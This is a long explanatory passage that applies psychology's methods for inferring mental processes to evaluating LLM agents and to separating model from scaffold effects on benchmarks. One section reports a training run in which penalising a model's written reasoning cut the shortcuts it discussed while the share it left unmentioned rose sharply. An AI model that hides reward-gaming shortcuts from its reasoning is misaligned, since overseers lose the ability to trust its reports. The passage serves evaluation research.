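If a parallel search has unlimited capacity, response times still rise with the number of items, because the search finishes only when the slowest item does, but each extra item adds less time than the one before. Sternberg's straight line was therefore good evidence against parallel search with unlimited capacity, but no evidence against parallel search with a fixed total capacity.

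Townsend complained that researchers still read a straight line as proof of serial search long after others had shown this was a mistake. Some defended the reading as a convenient convention, but he warned that people soon treat a convention as a fact. In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) still called serial and parallel systems "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment.

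### What can break a tie

Memory load is the number of items a person has to hold in mind. If response times stay flat as the load grows, that is good evidence of parallel search, provided it is implausible that a serial search would speed up by exactly enough to offset each added item. Rising times are less informative, because they show only that capacity is limited.

Response times are more useful for telling serial from parallel search when an experimenter slows one item at a time. Suppose two items each take 100 milliseconds to process, or 150 if the experimenter dims them. A serial search takes 200 milliseconds for two bright items, 250 if one is dim and 300 if both are. A parallel search with independent processes takes 100, 150 and 150, because the two delays overlap. The method assumes that dimming one item slows only that item. If the items share a fixed capacity, dimming one also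 slows the other. If none of that capacity is wasted, the times are again 200, 250 and 300, so the parallel search looks serial.

Errors can help distinguish serial from parallel search. If a display of letters disappears before people have finished with it, a serial search should leave at most one letter partly processed, while a parallel search may leave several. If people mistake E for F and O for Q in the same display more often than chance would explain, they were probably processing both letters at once. This inference assumes that partial processing causes confusion between similar letters. Townsend also points out that the test cannot rule out rapid switching between letters, with a little work done on each.

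Every method has such gaps, so Townsend recommends using more than one. Even then, the answer may hold only for a particular task. In pattern-matching experiments that he and Joan Gay Snodgrass ran, people seemed to process complex patterns serially and, less certainly, simple ones in parallel.

A wide range of tasks constrains a theory more than a single task does if the modeller has to keep the same mechanism and speeds throughout. Without that constraint, a good fit in many places is not enough. For example, the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, fits decisions by both people and fruit flies. The philosopher Carrie Figdor took this as strong evidence that flies and people make decisions through similar steps. Gamboa (2023), in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, replies that fitting a process model to behaviour is not, by itself, strong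 evidence for the process even in one species, so it cannot show that two species share it. The same objection would apply to fitting the model to an LLM agent's choices.

Brain data may not settle the matter, because researchers normally cannot observe a picture or a proposition directly and have to infer mental steps from indirect signs. Anderson discussed evidence that the right half of the brain is better at visual tasks and the left half at verbal ones. This might suggest that the brain stores information in two ways, but the halves may instead differ in the operations they perform. In one experiment, after people had learned faces in the same way, the right half had an advantage in easy comparisons and the left half in difficult ones.

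Parsimony, the preference for simpler theories, is only useful if people can agree on what is simple. Anderson thought parsimony favoured a single format for all information in the mind, because one set of laws could then cover everything. But he thought efficiency favoured separate formats for visual, verbal and abstract information. His analogy was the programming language Lisp, which originally stored everything in lists and later added arrays and text strings because lists were too slow for some jobs. Both arguments are reasonable but they support opposite conclusions, so neither is strong evidence.

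Intervention means changing the suspected mechanism and observing what happens. It can distinguish between two theories that predict the same ordinary behaviour but different effects from the change. Researchers have to assume that the change affects only its target and that the rest of the system does not compensate.

### Whether an agent used its plan

Suppose the coder in one bug-fixing agent follows its planner's plan, while the coder in another ignores the plan and works from the bug report. If the plan usually recommends what the coder would have done anyway, both agents may submit the same patches. A correct patch is then equally good evidence for either mechanism.

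The trajectory adds the order of the steps, but this helps only if the two mechanisms would produce different steps. Suppose the coder opens the file named in the plan on 92 of 100 bugs. This doesn't show that it almost always follows the plan if, on 90 of those 92, it would have opened the same file first from the bug report alone. Only the remaining ten of the 100 bugs can show whether the coder follows the plan, and it did so on two of them.

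An evaluator can create more informative cases by replacing each plan with one that names a different but believable file. If the coder opens that file first on 80 of 100 bugs, compared with only five under the original plans, the plan affects where it looks. If the figure stays at five, the coder is probably ignoring the plan. The replacement has to be believable because a coder might follow sensible plans but discard an absurd one. This test covers only the choice of file, so a coder that follows the plan to a file might still work out the repair by itself.

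Developers can also rule out some explanations by reading the scaffold's code, for instance by checking whether the plan reaches the coder's prompt. If it does, they cannot tell from the code whether the model used the plan, so mimicry remains possible inside the model call.

### Written reasoning and verbal reports

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the trajectory may include it. If the coder writes "the plan says to start with the date parser" and then opens that file, it seems natural to read the sentence as a record of how the coder chose the file. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether to trust people's reports of their own thinking in this way.

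In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their behaviour. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with plausible theories of why someone would act that way, and may be right only when the theory happens to be right.

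K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the value of a report depends on how researchers collect it. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a puzzle can report what is in short-term memory, such as the next move they are considering. Someone asked afterwards why they did something may have to guess, particularly if they never paid attention to the cause. The two positions are compatible on many points. The shoppers had probably never thought about position, so thinking aloud would not have revealed its effect either.

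The reasoning a model writes during a task is more like thinking aloud than explaining afterwards. It may also influence the model's actions, because the earlier text is part of the input used to produce the next words. But the text may not mention everything that affects an action, and training can change what it mentions.

Google described a case of this on 13 October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the discussed shortcuts would therefore have overstated the improvement. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

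Applying Ericsson and Simon's distinction would not have revealed this problem, because the model wrote its reasoning at the right time. The penalty changed how the model's reports related to its behaviour, as docking a participant's pay for admitting to a guess might in a human experiment. An evaluator therefore needs to know how developers trained a model before treating reasoning that mentions no shortcuts as evidence that the model took none.

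The rest of the trajectory provides a partial check on the model's written reasoning. If the coder writes that it ran the full test suite but the log shows one test, the log is better evidence. An evaluator can also edit the reasoning partway through a run, so that it names a different cause of the bug, and let the model continue. If the patch changes to match, the text affects the repair. If the patch stays the same, the model may have settled on it for reasons it did not write down, or it may have noticed and corrected the edit.

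## Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's

When two agents differ in both model and scaffold, an evaluator can often find out how much each contributed by running more combinations of the two. Suppose model A has run only in scaffold X, where it fixes 70% of bugs, and model B only in scaffold Y, where it fixes 50%. The 20-point gap could come from the models, the scaffolds or both. B could even be the better model. If A would fix 45% in Y and B would fix 75% in X, then B would beat A by 5 points in either scaffold, and A would have scored higher only because X is 25 points better than Y.

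Suppose the evaluator runs the two missing combinations and gets these results:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Model B | 55% | 50% | 52.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 55% | 58.75% |

The main effect of the model is the difference between the row averages, 12.5 points. The main effect of the scaffold is the difference between the column averages, 7.5 points. Together they make up the 20-point gap. The model and scaffold also interact, because X adds 10 points to A and only 5 to B. If the effects were additive, so that a scaffold helped every model equally, A would score 68.75% in X. It scores 1.25 points more than that, which is the interaction residual for this pairing.

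An experiment that runs every model in every scaffold has a crossed design. Public leaderboards rarely have one, because each team submits whatever combination it has built.

### Estimating the shares from leaderboards

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs from the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks taken from real issues in open-source Python projects. An agent resolves a task if its patch passes hidden tests. Bulut used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers, with agents as the students and tasks as the questions.

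If *p* is the probability that agent *a* resolves task *j*, the equation is

$$\ln\frac{p_{aj}}{1 - p_{aj}} = \mu_m + \gamma_s + \delta_a - b_j$$

The agent's ability is the sum of the model's contribution *μ*, the scaffold's contribution *γ* and an extra amount *δ* for that pair. When ability equals the task's difficulty *b*, the agent has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above *b* and 88% when it is two units above.

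Across all 166 runs, models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38% and pairs for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. For most runs, as for the two original results for A and B, the data therefore could not separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The percentages depended mostly on the equation's assumption that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution.

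Bulut then repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model. This left 35 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds. The model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, and the interval for the scaffold's share is 2% to 39%.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, gave more precise results. In most of its runs, agents attempt every task five times, and 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one scaffold.

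| Runs | Number | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, where models and scaffolds cross | 35 | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and scaffolds cross | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The benchmark team had run many models in one reference scaffold, Terminus 2, and Bulut used these runs for a further check. Bulut estimated each model's contribution without using any Terminus 2 runs, then compared that estimate with the model's ability in Terminus 2. Across 25 models the correlation was 0.95, so models that did well in other scaffolds nearly always did well in Terminus 2.

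Bulut also tested how well the equation predicts runs that were not used to fit it. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs combined a model and a scaffold that each appeared in other runs, but never together. The equation's predictions for these runs were off by 7.4 points on average. Using the average score of the same model's other runs as the prediction gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing the scaffold did not help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, knowing the scaffold helped a little, reducing the average error from 4.9 points to 4.1.

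Teams choose their models and scaffolds together, so none of these shares is a causal effect. If the most skilled teams also get early access to the best models, the models' share may include some gains that came from the teams' work.

### Whether the effects add up

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether model and scaffold effects are additive. Bulut, Ge and colleagues (2026) reported that the two combine without interacting, while Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of scaffolds changed from model to model. Six of Liu and colleagues' nine tests for an interaction were statistically significant.

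Bulut's results partly support both. Removing the pair term made the equation fit significantly worse on both benchmarks, so the effects are not strictly additive. But the pair term accounted for only 4% to 9% of the variance. Each SWE-bench run covers 500 tasks, which is enough for a statistical test to detect an interaction too small to matter for most purposes.

Some interactions between model and scaffold were large. An agent scaffold from the software company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, and gave GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%. GPT-4o scored 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. It was less common for a change of scaffold to reverse which model scored higher. Bulut found 15 cases in which two models had both run in the same two scaffolds, and the order reversed in only two of them, both with small gaps.

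The pair term probably overstates true interactions, because it also includes random variation between runs and anything the leaderboard's labels leave out, such as a newer version of the scaffold or a larger number of attempts. Bulut's 95% intervals for repeat submissions with the same model and scaffold labels contained the true ability only 58% of the time. Data errors can also add to the pair term. The files for two runs wrongly marked all or most tasks as unresolved, and including those runs would have made the pair variance more than five times as large.

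### How reliably a leaderboard ranks models

Someone buying an agent wants to rank complete systems, while someone choosing a model to build on wants to rank models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same results can be very reliable for one purpose and unreliable for the other. It uses generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests. The theory divides the variance in scores into signal, the differences the tester wants to measure, and noise, the differences caused by the particular test conditions.

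To rank models, the signal is the variance between models in their average ability over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind in the test. If every model attempts *n*_T tasks in each of *n*_S scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_T n_S}}$$

Here *σ*²_M is the variance between models, *σ*²_MT measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and *σ*²_MS measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them. The last term covers the remaining variation, including chance. The formula omits any benefit that a scaffold gives every model equally, because that benefit doesn't change the order of the models.

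More tasks reduce every term that has *n*_T in its denominator, but they leave the scaffold term alone. With unlimited tasks, reliability approaches a ceiling:

$$R_{\max} = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MS}/n_S}$$

For illustration, suppose *σ*²_M and *σ*²_MT are both 1, *σ*²_MS is 0.8 and *σ*²_e is 3.3.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.69 |
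| 2 | 200 | 400 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.71 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 0.89 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks barely helps, while spending the same number of runs on more scaffolds makes the ranking much more reliable.

If the aim is to rank complete systems instead, differences between scaffolds and between model-scaffold pairs become part of the signal. If the variance between scaffolds is 0.5, and scaffolds vary as much as models in which tasks suit them, 50 tasks are enough to rank the systems with a reliability of 0.96.

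Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from nearly 30,000 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They count the same language model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Across the benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability for ranking models by at most 0.097 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

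They also estimated how similar the model rankings from two scaffolds would be. This inter-scaffold reliability ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so two other scaffolds might produce much more similar rankings or almost unrelated ones.

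Scaffolds can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its score much. In the combined HAL data, Hardy and colleagues found an 84% probability that the tasks an agent does well on vary more between scaffolds than between models. Two agents with the same model but different scaffolds might each solve half the tasks, but different halves. Someone comparing only their total scores might conclude that the scaffold makes no difference.

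Testing on several benchmarks can improve a ranking of general ability. A model may be unusually good at one benchmark, and more tasks from that benchmark only measure this advantage more precisely. If evaluators spread the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks, such advantages partly cancel out, and the projected reliability rises from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

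They checked their estimates of the models' general ability against results on four outside benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of HAL scores. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models and the 95% intervals for the improvement all included zero.

The reliability figures apply only to the models in the data. If all the models are about equally good, *σ*²_M is small and no benchmark can rank them reliably without a lot of testing. Adding much weaker models would raise the reliability, but the benchmark would be no better at distinguishing the leading ones.

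### Running every model in every scaffold

Leaderboard analyses have to work around missing combinations of model and scaffold. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by running each of four open-weight models in each of four general-purpose scaffolds, with the same tasks, tool permissions and budgets. They repeated every task four times and used six benchmarks, although one model could not handle the images in two of them. They collected 52,168 trajectories, including some from additional systems and conditions.

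These are the average scores on 45 tasks from SWE-bench:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

MiniMax scores more than 30 points higher than DeepSeek in OpenCode but more than 5 points lower in Codex CLI. Codex CLI is the best scaffold for DeepSeek and Qwen, and the worst for MiniMax and Kimi. A leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would not have shown how much the results depend on the scaffold.

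The same study also measured the valid completion rate, the share of runs that end normally with a result the evaluator can score, whether or not it is correct. This measure can separate failures to solve the task from crashes, timeouts and missing submissions, but the scaffold with the higher rate doesn't always score higher. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that lasts several simulated days, Kimi completed every run validly in Codex CLI but scored 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents it completed 53% of its runs validly and scored 59, partly because unfinished runs earned credit for work already done.

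Zhang and colleagues calculated interaction residuals for the valid completion rate in the same way as in the two-by-two example. If *v*_mh is the rate for model *m* in scaffold *h*, the residual is

$$\Delta_{mh} = v_{mh} - \bar{v}_m - \bar{v}_h + \bar{v}$$

where the three averages are for the model, for the scaffold and for all pairs. Kimi's residual in Codex CLI was −17.6 points on the SWE-bench tasks and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long inputs. Averaged over all six benchmarks, it was only +0.1. Someone who saw that average would think Kimi and Codex CLI had no special strengths or weaknesses together, when in fact they had large ones that cancelled out.

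Developers who need one scaffold for several models can still make a reasonable choice. Zhang and colleagues scored each scaffold against the best one for each model, counting only credit from validly completed runs. OpenCode came first with 87.5 out of 100, ahead of Pi CLI at 77.1, and stayed first when they left out any one model or benchmark. The middle places were less stable. For instance, leaving out Kimi moved Codex CLI above Pi CLI.

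A medical study with a similar design also measured how much results vary between repeated runs of the same setup. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five scaffolds three times each on 107 tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient histories. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Differences between repeated runs therefore accounted for more of the variance than the scaffold's average effect.

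Wang and colleagues also found that scaffolds often differed mainly in whether the agent gave an answer at all. They compared scaffolds on the clinical calculations and the patient histories, across ten combinations of model and task type. In eight of these, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points on questions the agent answered in every scaffold, but the share of questions it answered differed by as much as 54 points. This suggests that a poor scaffold may barely affect the model's medical reasoning but stop it from giving an answer, for example by letting it run out of time.

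### How noise can look like a scaffold effect

A crossed design helps little if each combination has too few runs. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They ran each combination once on the same 15 retail tasks.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
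|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by as much as 0.267 and changed its rank among the three models. But with 15 tasks, that is a difference of four tasks. When the same researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tool-calling scaffold with identical settings, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because it passed two tasks it had previously failed. That change is half the largest scaffold effect in the table and twice the 0.067 gap between Sonnet and the other two models in that scaffold.

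GPT-4o solved six tasks in the tool-calling scaffold that it failed in ReAct, and two in ReAct that it failed in the tool-calling scaffold. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. The tests for the other models were also not significant. ReAct came last for all three models, which makes it more likely that ReAct is worse, but the results in the table are too noisy to show how much worse or to rank the models.

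### Why studies disagree about which matters more

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that scaffolds often affect results more than models do, at least on long tasks and among leading models of similar ability. Part of their evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference was nearly twice the 4.9-point range in scores among the six leading models in the standard scaffold.

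They also ran a crossed experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

For a given model, the variance between scaffolds averaged 18.5 squared points, 7.8 times the average variance of 2.4 between models on a given scaffold. This scaffold effect is convincing because all three models improved by at least 8.5 points between the minimal and full scaffolds. The models' order also changed in six of the nine comparisons of two models across two scaffolds, but these reversals are not convincing because many involve gaps of half a point to 3 points, and half a point is a single run out of the 200 per combination.

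*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that led to the opposite conclusion. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each, in Terminus-2 and in a scaffold from the model's own developer. After adjustment for benchmark difficulty, the best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds.

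One of the two ratios compares variances and the other compares ranges. Taking the square root of the variance ratio, 7.8, gives a ratio of 2.8 between standard deviations, which are in points instead of squared points. The studies still disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more. Bulut's analysis agrees with Shi and colleagues', but in HAL, Hardy and colleagues found that the variance between models and the variance between scaffolds were about equally likely to be larger. The studies used different models, scaffolds and tasks, and each choice can change the answer.

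Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, so the variance between models was small from the start. Shi and colleagues deliberately included both strong and weak models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5 nano. Bulut's SWE-bench data span three years of submissions, with scores from 0.4% to 79.2%.

Suppose a better scaffold adds 10 points to every model's score. If three models score 58%, 60% and 62% with the weaker scaffold, the variance between models is 2.7 and the variance between the two scaffolds is 25. If a model that scores 20% replaces the one that scores 58%, the variance between models rises to 374. Models now seem to matter far more, although the scaffold still adds 10 points.

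In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues found that for questions about long patient histories, the variance between scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance between models when they included all five models, and 1.45 times when they included only their three main models. The scaffolds and tasks were the same in both calculations, so the difference came from the choice of models.

HAL usually tests each benchmark with both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark, which makes large differences in score likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 68% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in a specialised scaffold and 34% in HAL's general one. The three scaffolds that Zhang, Xu and colleagues designed also differ widely, since the minimal one cannot retry a failed action or check its work. Scores would probably differ less between mature products.

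A scaffold can also hide differences between models by handling parts of the task itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested this with ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The benchmark's normal scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicate records and submitted the result. On one task, seven models submitted identical data with this scaffold. With a scaffold that left these decisions to the model, accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.

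*When Agents Fail* shows how much the choice of tasks matters. It reports scores for the same four models and four scaffolds on four benchmarks, so we can divide the variance on each benchmark using the row and column averages, as in the two-by-two example.

| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (multi-step service requests) | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 58% | 13% | 29% |
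| SWE-bench, 45 tasks (software issues) | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench (planning over long inputs) | 9% | 67% | 23% |

The model explains almost all of the variance in scores on VitaBench, but the scaffold explains most of it on LOCA-Bench. One reason may be that scaffolds differ in how they manage long inputs, which matters less for shorter tasks. Codex CLI was the best scaffold on LOCA-Bench for all four models, and MiniMax scored 87% with it, compared with 24% or less with the other three scaffolds.

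Even for one model, the size of the scaffold effect depends on the tasks. Shi and colleagues selected 82 especially hard tasks for a smaller benchmark, Harbor-Index. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of them in Codex, its developer's scaffold, and 19.5% in Terminus-2. That 8.5-point gap is slightly larger than GPT-5.5's 7.3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 when each model used its developer's scaffold. The comparison is rough because each task was run only once and 8.5 points is only seven tasks.

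There is therefore no general answer to how much of an agent's performance comes from its model. Replacing a very weak model will usually help more than improving the scaffold. A developer choosing between a few leading models may gain more from improving the scaffold, particularly if the current one is basic or the tasks are long. For that developer, the difference in points between the options under consideration is more useful than a share of variance calculated from someone else's selection of models and scaffolds.

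### What evaluators should disclose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every agent score to come with a harness card, a standard description of the scaffold. It would cover seven things:

- the environment in which the agent runs, with its limits on steps and time
- the tools and their error messages
- what goes into the model's input and how the scaffold shortens it
- the rules for retrying, handing over and stopping
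- the logs that the scaffold keeps
- the checks it makes on the model's output
- permissions and the points at which a human must approve an action

Readers could use a card to see when two scores are not comparable, but even complete descriptions of scaffolds X and Y would not show how model A performs in Y. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore also recommend that anyone comparing models either run them all in the same scaffold or use a crossed design with at least two models and two scaffolds. For a crossed design, they ask evaluators to report the variance between models, the variance between scaffolds, the size of the interaction and the number of times the order of two models changes.

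Using one standard scaffold is cheaper, but the ranking it gives may not hold in another. In the SWE-bench results from *When Agents Fail*, DeepSeek would have ranked first on a leaderboard based on Codex CLI and third on one based on OpenCode. A model can also perform worse in a standard scaffold than in a product its developer designed for it.

Someone choosing a finished agent gets the model and scaffold together, so they don't need to separate the two contributions. HAL's high reliability for complete systems suggests that leaderboards serve this purpose well. But the same scores don't justify claiming that one model is better than another.

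Bulut suggests a compromise in which a leaderboard runs every new model in one reference scaffold and runs a few strong models in every new scaffold. With 20 models and ten scaffolds, a full crossed design needs 200 combinations, while one reference scaffold and two reference models would need only 38. Leaderboards would also have to record the scaffold's version, the number of attempts, and the result of each attempt. These data would be enough to estimate the average effects of models and scaffolds. They would not reveal an interaction between a model and a scaffold that never ran together, so anyone planning to use such a pair should test it first.

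## Measuring what each component contributes

Evaluators can vary the parts within a scaffold, just as they vary whole models and scaffolds. For example, they can run the bug-fixing agent with and without its planner to measure the planner's contribution. Psychologists cannot remove a part from a healthy mind, so they developed two indirect methods: making a single mental step harder and timing the response, and studying people who have lost an ability after brain damage. Both methods depend on assumptions about how parts combine, and tests of agents often depend on similar assumptions without stating them.

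### Additive factors

In 1868 Franciscus Donders estimated how long a mental step took by timing a task that included it and subtracting the time for a similar task that did not. This works only if leaving out one step doesn't change the others. To avoid that assumption, Saul Sternberg proposed in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) that experimenters make a step take longer instead of removing it.

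In Sternberg's memory task, a person has to identify the digit on the screen and then compare it with the memorised digits. Blurring the digit should slow only the identification, and adding digits to memory should lengthen only the comparison. If one stage follows the other, the mean response time is

$$RT(F, G) = a(F) + b(G)$$

where *F* is the clarity of the digit and *G* is the number of digits in memory. Suppose blurring adds 70 milliseconds when there are two digits in memory. It should also add 70 when there are four. If it adds 110 instead, the two changes interact, which suggests that they affect the same stage. Sternberg found additive effects and, as *Additive Effects of Item-Specific and Congruency Sequence Effects* recounts, concluded that the two changes influence separate stages.

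*Timing the Brain* describes how Stanislas Dehaene applied this reasoning to a task in which people judge whether a number is above or below five. Spelling out the number ("three" instead of "3") should slow reading, and a number close to five should slow the comparison. In a related experiment, *Parsing a Cognitive Task* found that the distance between the numbers changed response times by 41 milliseconds and response complexity changed them by 249. None of the interactions between notation, distance and response complexity was statistically significant, as the theory of separate stages predicts.

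Additive times do not prove that the stages are separate. *Reading Aloud* describes a rival account, cascaded processing, in which each process passes on partial results before it finishes, and some models of this kind also predict additive times. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, agreed that additivity supports the theory of stages without implying it. But every alternative that had been shown to produce additive effects still contained distinct processes that an experimenter could change separately. These models therefore weaken the case for a strict sequence more than the case for separate parts.

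Tom Stafford and Kevin Gurney claimed that a single process could produce additive effects. They simulated the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. Sternberg replied that the effects in their simulation were not additive. If they had been, the delay caused by a conflicting word would have stayed constant as the strength of the colour changed, but it ranged from 1.00 to 1.77 units.

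To use this reasoning on agents, an evaluator needs a different rule for combining the parts, because the usual measure is a success rate. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, explains that when several parts contribute to one measure, researchers usually have to test how the contributions combine. The durations of successive stages add up, but the chances of completing them multiply, a rule that *Parallel effects of memory set activation and search* applies to errors in a memory task. Suppose a developer improves both the searcher and the coder in the bug-fixing agent:

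| | Old coder repairs 50% of located bugs | New coder repairs 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Old searcher locates 40% of bugs | 20% fixed | 30% fixed |
| New searcher locates 80% | 40% fixed | 60% fixed |

The new searcher raises the success rate from 20% to 40% with the old coder and from 30% to 60% with the new one. The gain is 20 points in one case and 30 in the other, so the effects interact when measured in percentage points. But the success rate doubles in both cases, as we would expect if neither component affected how well the other works. An interaction in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that two components influence each other.

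### Single and double dissociations

A patient who does badly on one kind of task but normally on another shows a single dissociation. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* reports on a patient, JB, who had a selective deficit in verbal short-term memory, and treats her case as evidence that the brain has a separate system for holding speech sounds. However, a single dissociation may also occur because one task is harder, so that mild damage to a shared system affects only that task.

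A double dissociation answers this objection by adding a second patient with the opposite pattern. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding. If speaking were just the harder task, nobody should speak normally but have trouble understanding.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof of this, by Schmidt and Biafora. Suppose a single process *p* determines both scores, and neither score ever falls when *p* rises:

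$$C = f(p), \qquad D = g(p)$$

If *C* is higher in condition 2 than in condition 1, then *p* must have risen. If *D* is lower in condition 2, then *p* must have fallen. *p* cannot have done both, so no single process of this kind can explain the results. The proof requires knowing which direction of each measure means better performance. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* discusses a method by Dunn and Kirsner for cases where this is unknown. They look for some conditions in which the two measures move in the same direction and others in which they move in opposite directions, because one of these patterns must be a double dissociation whichever direction is better.

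But ruling out a single process does not establish that the brain has two separable parts. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites older work in which damage to distributed neural networks without separate modules produced double dissociations. The brain may also reorganise after an injury, so a patient's behaviour reflects both the lost function and whatever has compensated for it. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) notes that local damage usually produces a syndrome rather than a single symptom.

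An evaluator can deliberately produce a double dissociation in an agent by removing one component at a time. Suppose the bug-fixing agent fixes 70% of bugs in large repositories and 70% of bugs that involve unusual dates. Without the searcher these rates are 40% and 70%, and without the checker they are 70% and 45%. The searcher therefore helps with large repositories and the checker with unusual dates, which an average over all bugs would not show. The agent's code already establishes that the components are separate, so the evaluator only needs the test to find out what each one does.

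### Why removing one part at a time misleads

Ablation means removing or disabling a component and measuring what changes. Evaluators usually start with the full agent and remove one component at a time. Like Donders's subtraction, this assumes that the rest of the system still works the same way.

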